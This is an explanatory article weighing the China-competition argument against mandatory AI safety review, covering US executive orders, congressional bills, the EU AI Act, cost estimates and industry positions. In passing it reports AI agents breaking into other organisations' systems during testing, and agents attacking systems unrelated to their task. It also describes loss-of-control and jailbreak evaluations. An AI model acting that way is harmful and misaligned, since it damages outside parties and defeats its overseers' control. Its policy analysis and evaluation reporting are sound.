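# Competition with China as an argument against mandatory AI safety review

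## What mandatory safety review is and where it stands

Mandatory safety review of artificial intelligence (AI) is a legal requirement that developers have a model examined for severe risks before they release it. In its strict form, the government can block the release. United States federal law contained no such requirement in early December 2026, although members of both parties were working on bills that would bring one closer. A prominent objection, the competition argument, is that if only American developers have to wait for an examiner, American AI will slow down while Chinese AI does not, and China will gain a lasting advantage. The strength of this argument depends a good deal on the kind of review a government is considering.

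### Models, evaluations and releases

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so lawmakers usually use the amount of computation used in training instead. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, sets the threshold at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The European Union's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" from 10²⁵, a tenth as much. Seemingly small disagreements like this have held up legislation before, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes in a comparison of American state bills with foreign rules.

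The same House bill has a usable definition of the severe risks an examiner would look for. It covers a foreseeable, material risk that a model contributes to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model might give someone help, not otherwise publicly available, with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon. It might, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or engage in conduct that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft. Or it might evade the control of its developer or user.

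Evaluators test for these dangers by giving the model tasks. For a cyber test, they can put the model in a simulated company network and record how far it gets through an attack. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos, an Anthropic model, and found that it could complete a 32-step attack on a corporate network with some reliability. The same attack would take people 20 hours. For a biological test, evaluators measure whether the model helps an untrained person more than public sources would. To test for loss of control, they check whether the model deceives its overseers or tries to get around restrictions. They also try to "jailbreak" the model, which means using prompts to get past its safeguards. None of these tests provides certainty. Even *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way that supports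 mandatory vetting, describes a finding of safety as an assessment rather than a scientific fact.

Training is the computation that produces a model's parameters. Before release, the company's own staff can use the model to write code or do research, sometimes while training is still under way. Release gives outsiders access, either through a service the developer can later shut off or as an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, so nobody can recall it. Developers also release models in stages. Anthropic, for example, held Mythos back from the public and gave it first to selected private organisations and the federal government so they could take precautions.

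A rule that applies only at release lets a developer train its next model and use the current one in-house during the review. The review then delays customer access and revenue more than research, which weakens the competition argument. But such a rule also misses problems that occur before release. 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, reported for the Chinese business outlet Yicai that OpenAI and Anthropic both confirmed in the summer of 2026 that their AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had broken into other organisations' systems during testing.

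### Forms of oversight

The weakest form of mandatory safety review is disclosure. A developer must publish how it assesses and limits risk and must report serious incidents, but it decides for itself when to release its models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act work mainly this way, and Illinois has added annual independent audits.

Under voluntary testing, a developer lets a government body examine a model before release and can stop cooperating at any time. Mandatory testing without a veto removes that choice but leaves the release decision with the developer. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines such a framework, in which developers must let CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing body, test their models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead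 if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute concludes that the requirement would constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up.

Testing with a power to block keeps models that fail off the market. Sexton wants this for the most powerful American models, and in China the internet regulator must already clear public-facing generative AI services before launch. The strongest form of review, licensing of development, would require developers to get permission before building a model. A bill in the 118th U.S. Congress (2023 to January 2025) went some way towards this by proposing an AI Safety Review Office that would have overseen frontier models, advanced chips and cloud computing.

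Every form of mandatory review also needs an examiner, and supporters of review disagree about who it should be. A government body can see classified intelligence and has no clients to please. But it may be slow, and Sexton concedes that the Food and Drug Administration can take years to make decisions, while frontier models appear every few months. A White House could also misuse its control over releases. Private auditors under government licence might work faster and be more independent of politics, but the developers would pay them, which would tempt them to be lenient. The Institute for Security and Technology doubts that private auditors would be faster. It argues that with only about five frontier developers to examine, a government team could be quicker than a private industry that does not yet exist.

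The competition argument is strongest against licensing and a power to block, because either can delay a developer indefinitely. If the examiner has a deadline and no veto, the deadline limits the formal delay. Politicians do not always make these distinctions. According to Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, the Trump administration has invoked China against even basic transparency rules. Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, calls the argument debunked because California has had its law, SB 53, for most of a year and is still home to many of the leading companies. That is fair evidence about disclosure rules, but SB 53 does not make developers wait for permission to release a model, so California's experience is weak evidence about the effects of a power to block.

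### Federal policy

Federal AI testing in the United States is formally voluntary. CAISI was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the spring and summer of 2026; Trahan, writing in December, calls the government's main AI testing office the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. CAISI examines models under agreements with their developers, including testing agreements from May 2026. Ball and Frazier write that the leading companies were already handing over models voluntarily by the start of that month. Sexton puts CAISI's budget at $15 million, which he considers too little for systematic testing, and asks Congress for at least $100 million a year.

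The president probably cannot make testing compulsory alone. Ball and Frazier examined the likely statutes and found none that fit well. The closest was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for securing industrial supplies in an emergency. President Biden used it in a 2023 order to require AI testing, and President Trump rescinded the order in 2025. Ball and Frazier think the act's information-gathering power is suited to inspecting books and supply chains, and that compelling disclosure of a model would stretch that power. They prefer a voluntary arrangement anyway, partly because it might prevent a mandatory one. If they are right about the law, a lasting review requirement would need an act of Congress.

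On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), which credits American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to stifle innovation with burdensome regulation. The order nonetheless set up a route for testing:

- Agencies develop a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency uses it to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models".
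- Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they pass it to other trusted partners, a step that can itself come before general release.
- Government and developer together choose the partners that get early access, with the aim of strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure.

A separate clause bars reading these provisions as authorizing mandatory licensing or preclearance. The 30-day period was 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Industry leaders had reportedly pressed for 14 days, according to The Record.

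The agencies finished the framework by its 1 August deadline, but the White House would not disclose its contents or say when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). It had still not published the document on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. At a meeting on 4 August, officials told companies that they would not, for now, use the framework to test open-weight models, which are the only models whose release a developer cannot undo.

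In practice the government has gone well beyond invitations. In June it temporarily forced Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market with an export-control directive. 高 reports that at the end of that month OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to trusted partners at the government's request, with officials approving customers one by one. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Yicai that a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House sees a national security risk. Sexton goes further, saying that the government already has a standing veto over releases. A review law should therefore be compared with these improvised interventions, which it would at least partly replace. Developers cannot plan around them because nobody has published the criteria.

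At the end of September the White House added a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed. It provides for internal controls and independent audits. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called it "morally binding" and that the White House announced no means of enforcement.

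### Bills in Congress

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, it grew out of the Great American AI Act, a broader discussion draft that also covered AI literacy, the workforce and international standards. The bill would place more duties on larger developers. Every frontier developer would publish a report on the capabilities and risks of each new model it deploys. Companies with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also write a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in spending would have to retain an independent verification organisation, a federally licensed private body with access to unredacted records at any time. Spending includes security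 and evaluation as well as training, under the definitions in the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026).

The verifier judges whether precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who can suspend or restrict the model's development, deployment or internal use. A provisional order expires after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary renews the final order based on a new finding. The developer can demand a hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to court.

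Sexton objects that under the bill nobody, public or private, has to decide before release whether a model should go out. The bill therefore combines continuous private assessment with federal emergency orders, but does not impose mandatory pre-release review in the strict sense. Some of its provisions should appeal to people who worry that review slows development or release. Federal officials could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk only through emergency orders, and the bill would override state rules on transparency, auditing and incident reports for such risks.

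A draft Senate bill goes further. In September, Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and developers could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had not published a text or settled how much power the government would have or who would run the tests, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which drew on Reuters reporting.

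Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had proposed compulsory testing a year earlier. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of September 2025 would bar developers from deploying advanced systems without taking part in an evaluation programme at the Department of Energy. In mid-September 2026 the two were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill of July 2026, would require developers to keep the ability to slow or shut down their models and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to act, but it sets no conditions on release (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*).

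By 17 September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In the November elections the Democrats won both chambers, which they will control from January 2027. Two proposals have advanced since. On 19 November, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline of a SAFE AI Act, but the bill text is not yet out. The act would require safety frameworks and incident reports, and would give the government emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*). It would let states adopt stricter rules, while the FRONTIER Act and the Senate draft would limit their ability to do so.

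Trahan announced on 1 December that she was rewriting the FRONTIER Act. The new version would place independent evaluators inside the largest companies and let the government order corrections or pause a model if a developer fails to adequately reduce catastrophic risk. That threshold is lower than imminent catastrophe, and it would move the bill closer to what opponents of review fear. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects that the new Congress could bring a federal standard. But Trump still opposed federal legislation at the end of September, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

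### The European Union

A company can release a general-purpose AI model in the EU without official approval. The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to notify the European Commission, test the models themselves, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and require the provider to restrict it, withdraw it from the market or recall it. It can also fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

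| Scheme | Who reviews | When | For how long | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements (voluntary) | CAISI | Before release | No statutory period | Only the developer |
| Executive order of June 2026 (voluntary) | Federal agencies | Before release to trusted partners | Up to 30 days | Only the developer, under the order itself |
| FRONTIER Act as introduced (bill) | Private verifiers under federal licence | Continuously | No waiting period | Secretary of Commerce, by emergency order of up to 45 or 90 days |
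| Senate draft (no text in September 2026) | In dispute | Before release | Not settled | Government, subject to challenge in court |
| SAFE AI Act (outline) | Outside reviewers | Before wide use | Bill text to come | Government, in an emergency |
| EU AI Act (in force) | The developer, with evaluations by the Commission | Developer throughout, Commission usually after launch | No waiting period | Commission, usually after launch |

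## The argument in five premises, and who makes it

Politicians and companies usually make the competition argument in a sentence or two. Written out in full, it has five premises:

1. Mandatory review slows the developers it binds.
2. China's developers do not face a similar slowdown.
3. The American lead is small enough for the difference to matter.
4. Being ahead in AI brings a large and lasting advantage.
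5. That advantage outweighs the risk that review would remove.

If all five hold, the United States should not require review.

The effect of review on the American lead depends on whether companies can keep training while they wait for approval. Suppose American models are eight months ahead and review delays each new model by one month, while Chinese developers lose no time. If American companies keep training during the review, every model comes out a month late, but the delays do not add up, and the lead in released models settles at seven months. If companies have to stop work until they get approval, they lose another month with each generation, and after eight generations the lead is gone. Even then, the lost time is a reason against review only if being ahead is worth more than avoiding the attacks and accidents that review would prevent.

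Without any one of the premises, only a weaker conclusion follows:

| If this is false | What remains of the argument |
|---|---|
| Review slows developers | An objection to particular schemes, such as a review with no deadline |
| Chinese developers do not face a similar slowdown | Review delays the benefits of AI in both countries but does not change who is ahead |
| The lead is small enough for the difference to matter | A limit on delay: the United States can spend part of its lead on safety, but not all of it |
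| Being ahead brings a large and lasting advantage | An ordinary commercial reason to keep review quick and cheap |
| The advantage outweighs the risk | A reason to choose the fastest review that works and to seek an agreement with China |

Someone who thinks each premise is 80 per cent likely, and treats them as independent, should put the chance that all five hold at about 33 per cent. A person who expects Chinese dominance to be disastrous may still want to guard against it at those odds, but a person who fears an AI catastrophe can reason the same way.

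### Objections that do not depend on China

Critics of review often mix the competition argument with objections that would be just as strong if China had no AI industry. Castro makes several of these objections in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, a May 2026 article for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. He was responding to Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House National Economic Council. Hassett had said that the administration was studying an order that would require advanced AI systems to be "proven safe" before release, much like drugs.

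Castro's competition argument is brief. He writes that companies develop models in months, while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) takes five to nine years to review the safety of a new aircraft. He argues that requiring permission would cause delay and discourage experiment, and that foreign competitors would face fewer constraints. He covers the premises that review would slow companies down and that the slowdown would be one-sided, but he does not name China or estimate the American lead, and he assumes, without arguing for it, that leadership is valuable. His only measure of delay is the aircraft figure, which is far longer than the 30 days in the June executive order. The comparison works better as a warning against giving an agency unlimited time.

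He also argues that review would not work, because other countries will go on producing frontier models, some of them open-weight. He says restricting American providers would do little to stop determined criminals, and compares this to the debates over end-to-end encryption. If Castro is right, review removes hardly any risk, and even a small competitive disadvantage outweighs that benefit. But this is hard to reconcile with the idea that America has a lead worth protecting. If foreign models match American ones immediately, there is no lead to lose, and if they arrive several months later, holding back a dangerous American model gives defenders that time to fix their systems. The objection also applies only to misuse, since criminals' access to a foreign hacking tool is no reason to release an American model that might escape its developer's control.

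Castro's third objection is that officials would abuse the power to approve models. He cites a dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War, which he thinks would have gone very differently if the government could have held up all of the company's commercial releases. He adds that AI models resemble publications, which Americans do not have to submit for approval. *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026) makes only the argument about political abuse. Loesel argues that a government able to block a company's revenue can extract concessions, and that a later administration might demand changes to what a model says about federal policy. Loesel's example is China, where algorithm registration began as a light requirement and became a licensing system once regulators started withholding approval.

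This is a serious objection to a badly drafted law, but it is less persuasive as a defence of current practice. Garekar (2026) reports in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that the White House banned two Anthropic models for a couple of weeks in June 2026, when there was no review statute. Loesel's example also counts against the competition argument, since a Chinese developer waiting for approval loses time too.

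In September 2026, David Sacks raised a further objection, that review entrenches large firms. Sacks was the White House AI and crypto czar until March and chairs the president's science advisory council. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told the two companies to stop demanding an approval process that would supersede product liability and asking for a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". Entrenchment would harm newer American companies and their customers, but it would help China only if those companies would have advanced the frontier faster than the incumbents.

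### From Facebook to the White House

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing to China to 2017, when the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The next year Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, testified before the US Senate after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data. He said that if the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors" that operated under different rules. His claim was about commercial rivals. It included the premise that restrictions would slow the United States but not China, but not the premise that whoever leads in AI could dominate the world.

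That idea became influential under President Biden. According to Transformer, people around the administration came to believe that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities, was close, and that the first country to build it would gain lasting dominance. The administration restricted China's access to advanced chips in October 2022 and issued its order on AI testing a year later. So officials who took the strategic value of a lead very seriously tried to slow China down rather than give up testing.

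Opponents of regulation have cited competition with China as a reason to reject mandatory safety testing. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before release. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website that urged Californians to contact their representatives and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The firm's co-founder Marc Andreessen had already written that Chinese global dominance was the greatest risk of AI. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

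In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on the day President Trump revoked Biden's order. Sacks said R1 showed how competitive the race was, and that the order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". His comment contains three of the argument's premises: that regulation slows American companies, that China would not slow down too, and that the American lead is narrow. The following month Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) pairs this remark with Vance's warning in the same speech that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their armed forces and surveillance.

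Companies and their lobbyists took up the theme. OpenAI's March 2025 submission to the White House mentioned China more than 30 times, by Transformer's count, and in connection with every policy it proposed. In May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which never became law. Supporters warned that the United States would lose an AI arms race without it. That August OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a political fund that raised over $100 million. One of its aims was to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

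By then people in the White House disagreed about what winning meant. Sriram Krishnan, an adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. Sacks defined victory as a world that runs on American technology rather than China's, which is a goal about market share. Achieving it would give the United States money and influence, and a safety review that kept American products off the market for long could make that goal harder to reach. But defining victory this way makes the final premise harder to defend, because a loss of market share is much easier to recover from than a catastrophe with many deaths.

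### Developers who now ask for rules

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had mixed feelings about SB 1047, and in 2025 his company supported transparency laws instead. He has said that it was unclear at the time what form the dangers would take or how best to test for them, so a detailed law might have created pointless duties and missed the most important risks.

In June 2026 Amodei decided that this had changed. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* cites the hacking ability of Anthropic's own Mythos model as the main evidence. It proposes a system modelled on the FAA, in which qualified third parties would test every model above a compute threshold for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block or reverse a release only because of those risks, and the law would have to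 protect companies from political favouritism.

Amodei wants a government veto even though he accepts a very strong form of the premise that being ahead brings a large advantage. In the same essay he writes that a country with powerful AI facing one three years behind would be like Second World War Marines facing medieval swordsmen. But he rejects the idea that the United States has no time to spare. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, he said that a country with a two-year lead could perhaps use six months of it to make its systems safe, while an evenly matched race would leave no good options. His call in the essay for tighter export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment fits this view, because such controls lengthen the lead without making American companies work faster.

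The position gained support within the industry over the summer. In late July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if necessary. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao (Fortune, 2026). Another signatory, the OpenAI researcher Alex Zhao, compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that governments afraid of falling behind might tolerate catastrophic risks, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

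On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for a coordinated slowdown because AI was doing more and more of the work of building its successors and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. Under his plan, companies would first give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, with help from their governments where the law was an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei does not insist on this order. Anthropic immediately committed to giving outside evaluators this access.

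Amodei also said that developers in democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slow by more, the Chinese projects could pull ahead, which he considers a grave danger. This version of the competition argument allows some delay but caps it. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports this cap and objects that nobody can apply it without saying what the lead consists of, since one country can be ahead in mathematics while the other is ahead in robotics or in the use of AI in factories.

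Amodei has kept to this position since. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) rejects a pause partly because, he argues, authoritarian states must not build AI first. He also calls for a law requiring risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators and speed limits on AI that improves itself. Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, reports that Amodei said in December he would support a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China.

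OpenAI has moved further from its 2025 position, though not as far as Anthropic. In June 2026 it proposed an independent evaluator, which the Institute for Security and Technology notes could not block a release. On 9 September the company's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), asked Congress for mandatory national safety requirements in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. The requirements would include common testing, independent assessment and incident reporting, and would apply only to the handful of companies building the most capable systems. Lehane also used competition as an argument for strong safeguards, writing that the United States needs them for lasting leadership because people and institutions will not adopt technology they distrust. He still warned against rules that would drive innovation overseas.

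Lehane's post does not ask for a federal veto. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, lists compulsory evaluation gates before deployment among OpenAI's requests, but the gate in the post is one that OpenAI introduced for its own model, Astra, before wider use inside the company. Lehane wants governments to set shared standards for when development should slow or stop, but he does not say who would enforce them.

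### The White House response

Trump responded to Amodei the next day, during a trip to Ireland. Asked whether the industry should slow down or face regulation, he said the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). He accepted that guardrails were possible but said critics were raising dangers "that won't happen". House Speaker Mike Johnson was more moderate and wanted some safety measures, provided the United States did not lose its edge, which he called a matter of national security.

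Trump soon went further and called the warnings "a hoax", Garekar reports. If the danger is imaginary, any advantage over China outweighs it, and the final premise needs no further defence. But the dispute is then about whether the risks are real, which has little to do with China. Trump's only answer to people who believe in the risks was that winning would help to deal with them.

Sacks said little that depended on China. He accused Amodei of "regulatory capture" and said that companies frightened by their own unreleased models should slow down without waiting for permission. He argued that product liability already gave them a strong reason to be careful. That advice is hard to reconcile with the competition argument, because if American companies all slowed down voluntarily, China would gain as much time as it would if a law had slowed them. Sacks could reply that other American companies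 would overtake any that slowed down, so the country would lose little. That would protect the national lead, but voluntary restraint would then do little for safety.

### Abiri and Ó hÉigeartaigh

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, calls the belief that a country should give up safety oversight to win in AI the "Regulation Sacrifice". In Abiri's analysis it rests on three assumptions:

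- **Durable lead:** the extra speed from deregulation produces a technological advantage that lasts.
- **Low drag:** removing safety rules makes innovation faster.
- **Net strategic benefit:** racing ahead without safeguards makes the country more secure overall.

Abiri considers all three false. They correspond roughly to the premises about lasting advantage, the slowdown, and the balance between advantage and risk. None of them concerns whether Chinese developers face similar constraints, so Abiri's framework omits one of the easier ways the competition argument could fail. Abiri also attacks an extreme version of the argument, which holds that every month of extra speed is worth more to security than any reduction in risk. Castro and Johnson, who both want some safeguards, do not need so strong a claim. Much of the research Abiri cites to show that rules can encourage innovation is about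 environmental regulation, which may be a poor guide to the effects of a pre-release veto.

The point about durability is stronger. Abiri cites a performance gap between American and Chinese models that shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. If leads disappear that quickly, the United States may well lose its lead through a short delay, but the lead was not worth much. Defenders of the competition argument therefore need a reason to expect that a lead this fragile now will be secure later.

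Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) describe the usual reason in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*. According to what they call the dominance doctrine, AI systems will eventually do most of the research that improves AI. The country with the better systems will then improve them faster, so even a small lead will grow until nobody can catch up. That country can also use its systems to develop weapons that neutralise its rivals' defences. This would give it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for lasting dominance over all rivals. The doctrine assumes that people will still control AI at that stage. Someone who doubts this can accept all the doctrine's predictions about speed and still conclude that winning the race would be a disaster.

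Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI governance, examines the same scenario in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). In the passages that Amadori and colleagues quote, he identifies the assumptions behind it, including that AI can accelerate AI research and that, past some point, the leader can keep or extend its lead indefinitely. He grants that such a change is plausible. The "fiction" of the title is the story that the United States and China are already racing for decisive advantage. According to a Transformer article by one of his co-authors, the criticism is that this story misrepresents China's aims and could bring about the race it describes.

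The competition argument could hold even if Beijing is not aiming for AGI, because Chinese companies could overtake slower American ones while pursuing ordinary commercial goals. A stronger objection is that the argument may be a self-fulfilling prophecy, a harm that the five premises leave out. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the Trump administration published a plan that opened by announcing a race for global dominance. One Chinese participant complained that this made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. One participant's remark is weak evidence that this effect is common, but if it is, making the competition argument helps produce the unregulated Chinese rivals on which the argument depends.

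### Commercial interests

Each side accuses the other of self-interest. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed to slow it down. An opinion article in The Daily Wire accused the company of exploiting real geopolitical risks to justify rules that would cement its dominance. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) had predicted such accusations on the day of the June essay. On the other side, Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies, and Transformer lists Sacks as an investor in Palantir, Meta, Amazon and xAI. Transformer also discloses that its own main funder, Coefficient Giving, focuses on catastrophic risks and has paid for research by think tanks that shaped Biden's chip controls.

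Someone with a stake in the outcome can still be right. Zuckerberg had an obvious reason to resist regulation in 2018, but that has no bearing on how strictly China regulates its companies, which outsiders can investigate for themselves. They have more reason to worry about motives when they have to take a company's word for something, such as how long a government test would delay its engineers or how good its unreleased models are. A company that wants lighter rules benefits from describing the delay as long and China as close behind. If it is also looking for investors, it benefits from describing itself as far ahead.

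There is some reason for caution when AI companies invoke competition with China. Transformer, citing the *New Yorker*, reports that in 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars of public money to match it. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Companies have also used the rivalry to support incompatible policies. Nvidia, which sells chips, maintains that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers and does not sell chips, wants to keep the best chips out of China. In 2025 OpenAI cited China as a reason to loosen copyright restrictions on training data. These companies may all be sincere, but their agreement on the importance of beating China means little when they disagree about how to do it.

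Trump and Sacks are also both suspicious of the developers' calls for regulation, but for conflicting reasons. Trump says strong rules would drive the companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy", while Sacks says rules would protect them from newer rivals. A law might do either, depending on its thresholds and costs, but it could hardly do both to the same company.

OpenAI's change of position may deserve more weight, since a company that profits from quick releases has asked for tests that could delay them. Lehane says the company now supports some state bills it had not endorsed before because of a recent jump in AI capabilities. Sacks offers a less flattering explanation, that the companies could be sued if their products enable a damaging cyberattack, and Stanciuc observes that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind. OpenAI's request is therefore modest evidence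 that its leaders think they can tolerate mandatory testing. Lehane did not ask for a veto, so the request is not evidence that they could tolerate one.

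## What review costs AI developers

Testing a frontier model costs a tiny fraction as much as training it. Review can still be expensive if it takes engineers away from other work, keeps a finished model off the market, or leaves a company unable to plan because it can't predict what officials will do. Events in 2026 give some idea of how large these costs are, although no American developer has yet gone through a mandatory federal review with a deadline.

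### Money and staff

According to News Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has £360 million in government funding, while CAISI will receive about $10 million in 2026. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that CAISI needs at least $84 million a year, not $15 million, to do the AI readiness work the White House has assigned it. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes an enlarged CAISI that would cost $67 million to $155 million a year, plus $155 million to $275 million to set up.

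Good tests are also getting more expensive. AISI found that an evaluation can understate an AI agent's abilities if it limits the agent's compute, and longer tasks need far more compute. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* reports that an agent uses thousands of tokens, or word fragments, on a task that takes a human expert a minute, millions on one that takes an hour and billions on one that takes a week.

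OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* lists prices for the strongest version of GPT-5.6 at $5 per million tokens the model reads and $30 per million it writes. A billion tokens therefore cost between $5,000 and $30,000 before discounts. If an examiner set 100 week-long tasks and allowed ten attempts at each, the bill would be $5 million to $30 million, even if each attempt used only a billion tokens. That is a small sum for a frontier developer, but it could use up CAISI's annual budget on a single model. A review that costs the developer little can therefore still be slow, because the examiner cannot afford to work quickly. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised the government a "significant compute allocation" for testing and research. That would help examiners work faster, but it would also make them depend on a company they examine.

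Developers already do much of this work. OpenAI ran automated attacks against GPT-5.6's safeguards, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on A100 chips, an older Nvidia model. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that comes to more than $1.4 million. In the month before it launched its Fable 5 model, Anthropic moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards. Those people had less time to improve the next model, but no law required the move. A law requiring review would add only the work developers would otherwise skip and the hours their engineers spend with examiners.

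### Alexander's estimate and Krishnan's reply

Scott Alexander estimated the cost of safety rules in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a 2025 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten. He put the annual budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that test models for dangerous abilities, at $5 million and $15 million. Companies pay higher salaries, so he allowed $25 million for a developer doing similar work. He expected the training of GPT-6 to cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so testing would be at most 0.1 per cent of the total. People at AI companies told him that most of the cost would come from complexity, personnel and delay, and suggested 1 per cent instead. He added perhaps another 1 per cent for the demands he expected next, independent audits and chips that report their location.

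Alexander put the American advantage over China in compute at tenfold and equated that with a lead of one to two years. If safety rules make each training run 2 per cent more expensive, the same money buys a run about 9.8 times the size of China's largest (10 ÷ 1.02). If each doubling of compute is worth the same amount of time, the 2 per cent cost shortens the lead by three to six days.

The percentage would be higher for a smaller developer. A company that only just met the FRONTIER Act's lower spending threshold, $1 billion over three years, would spend 7.5 per cent of it on testing at $25 million a year. A bigger limitation is that Alexander estimated the cost of light rules only. The bills he considered would require companies to publish their safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test for abilities that could cause a catastrophe and tell the government what they found, but would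 not let anyone delay a release. On his scale, losing a month of lead is equivalent to a 10 to 21 per cent increase in training costs. A review that set American AI back by a month would therefore be equivalent to five to ten times the cost of those rules.

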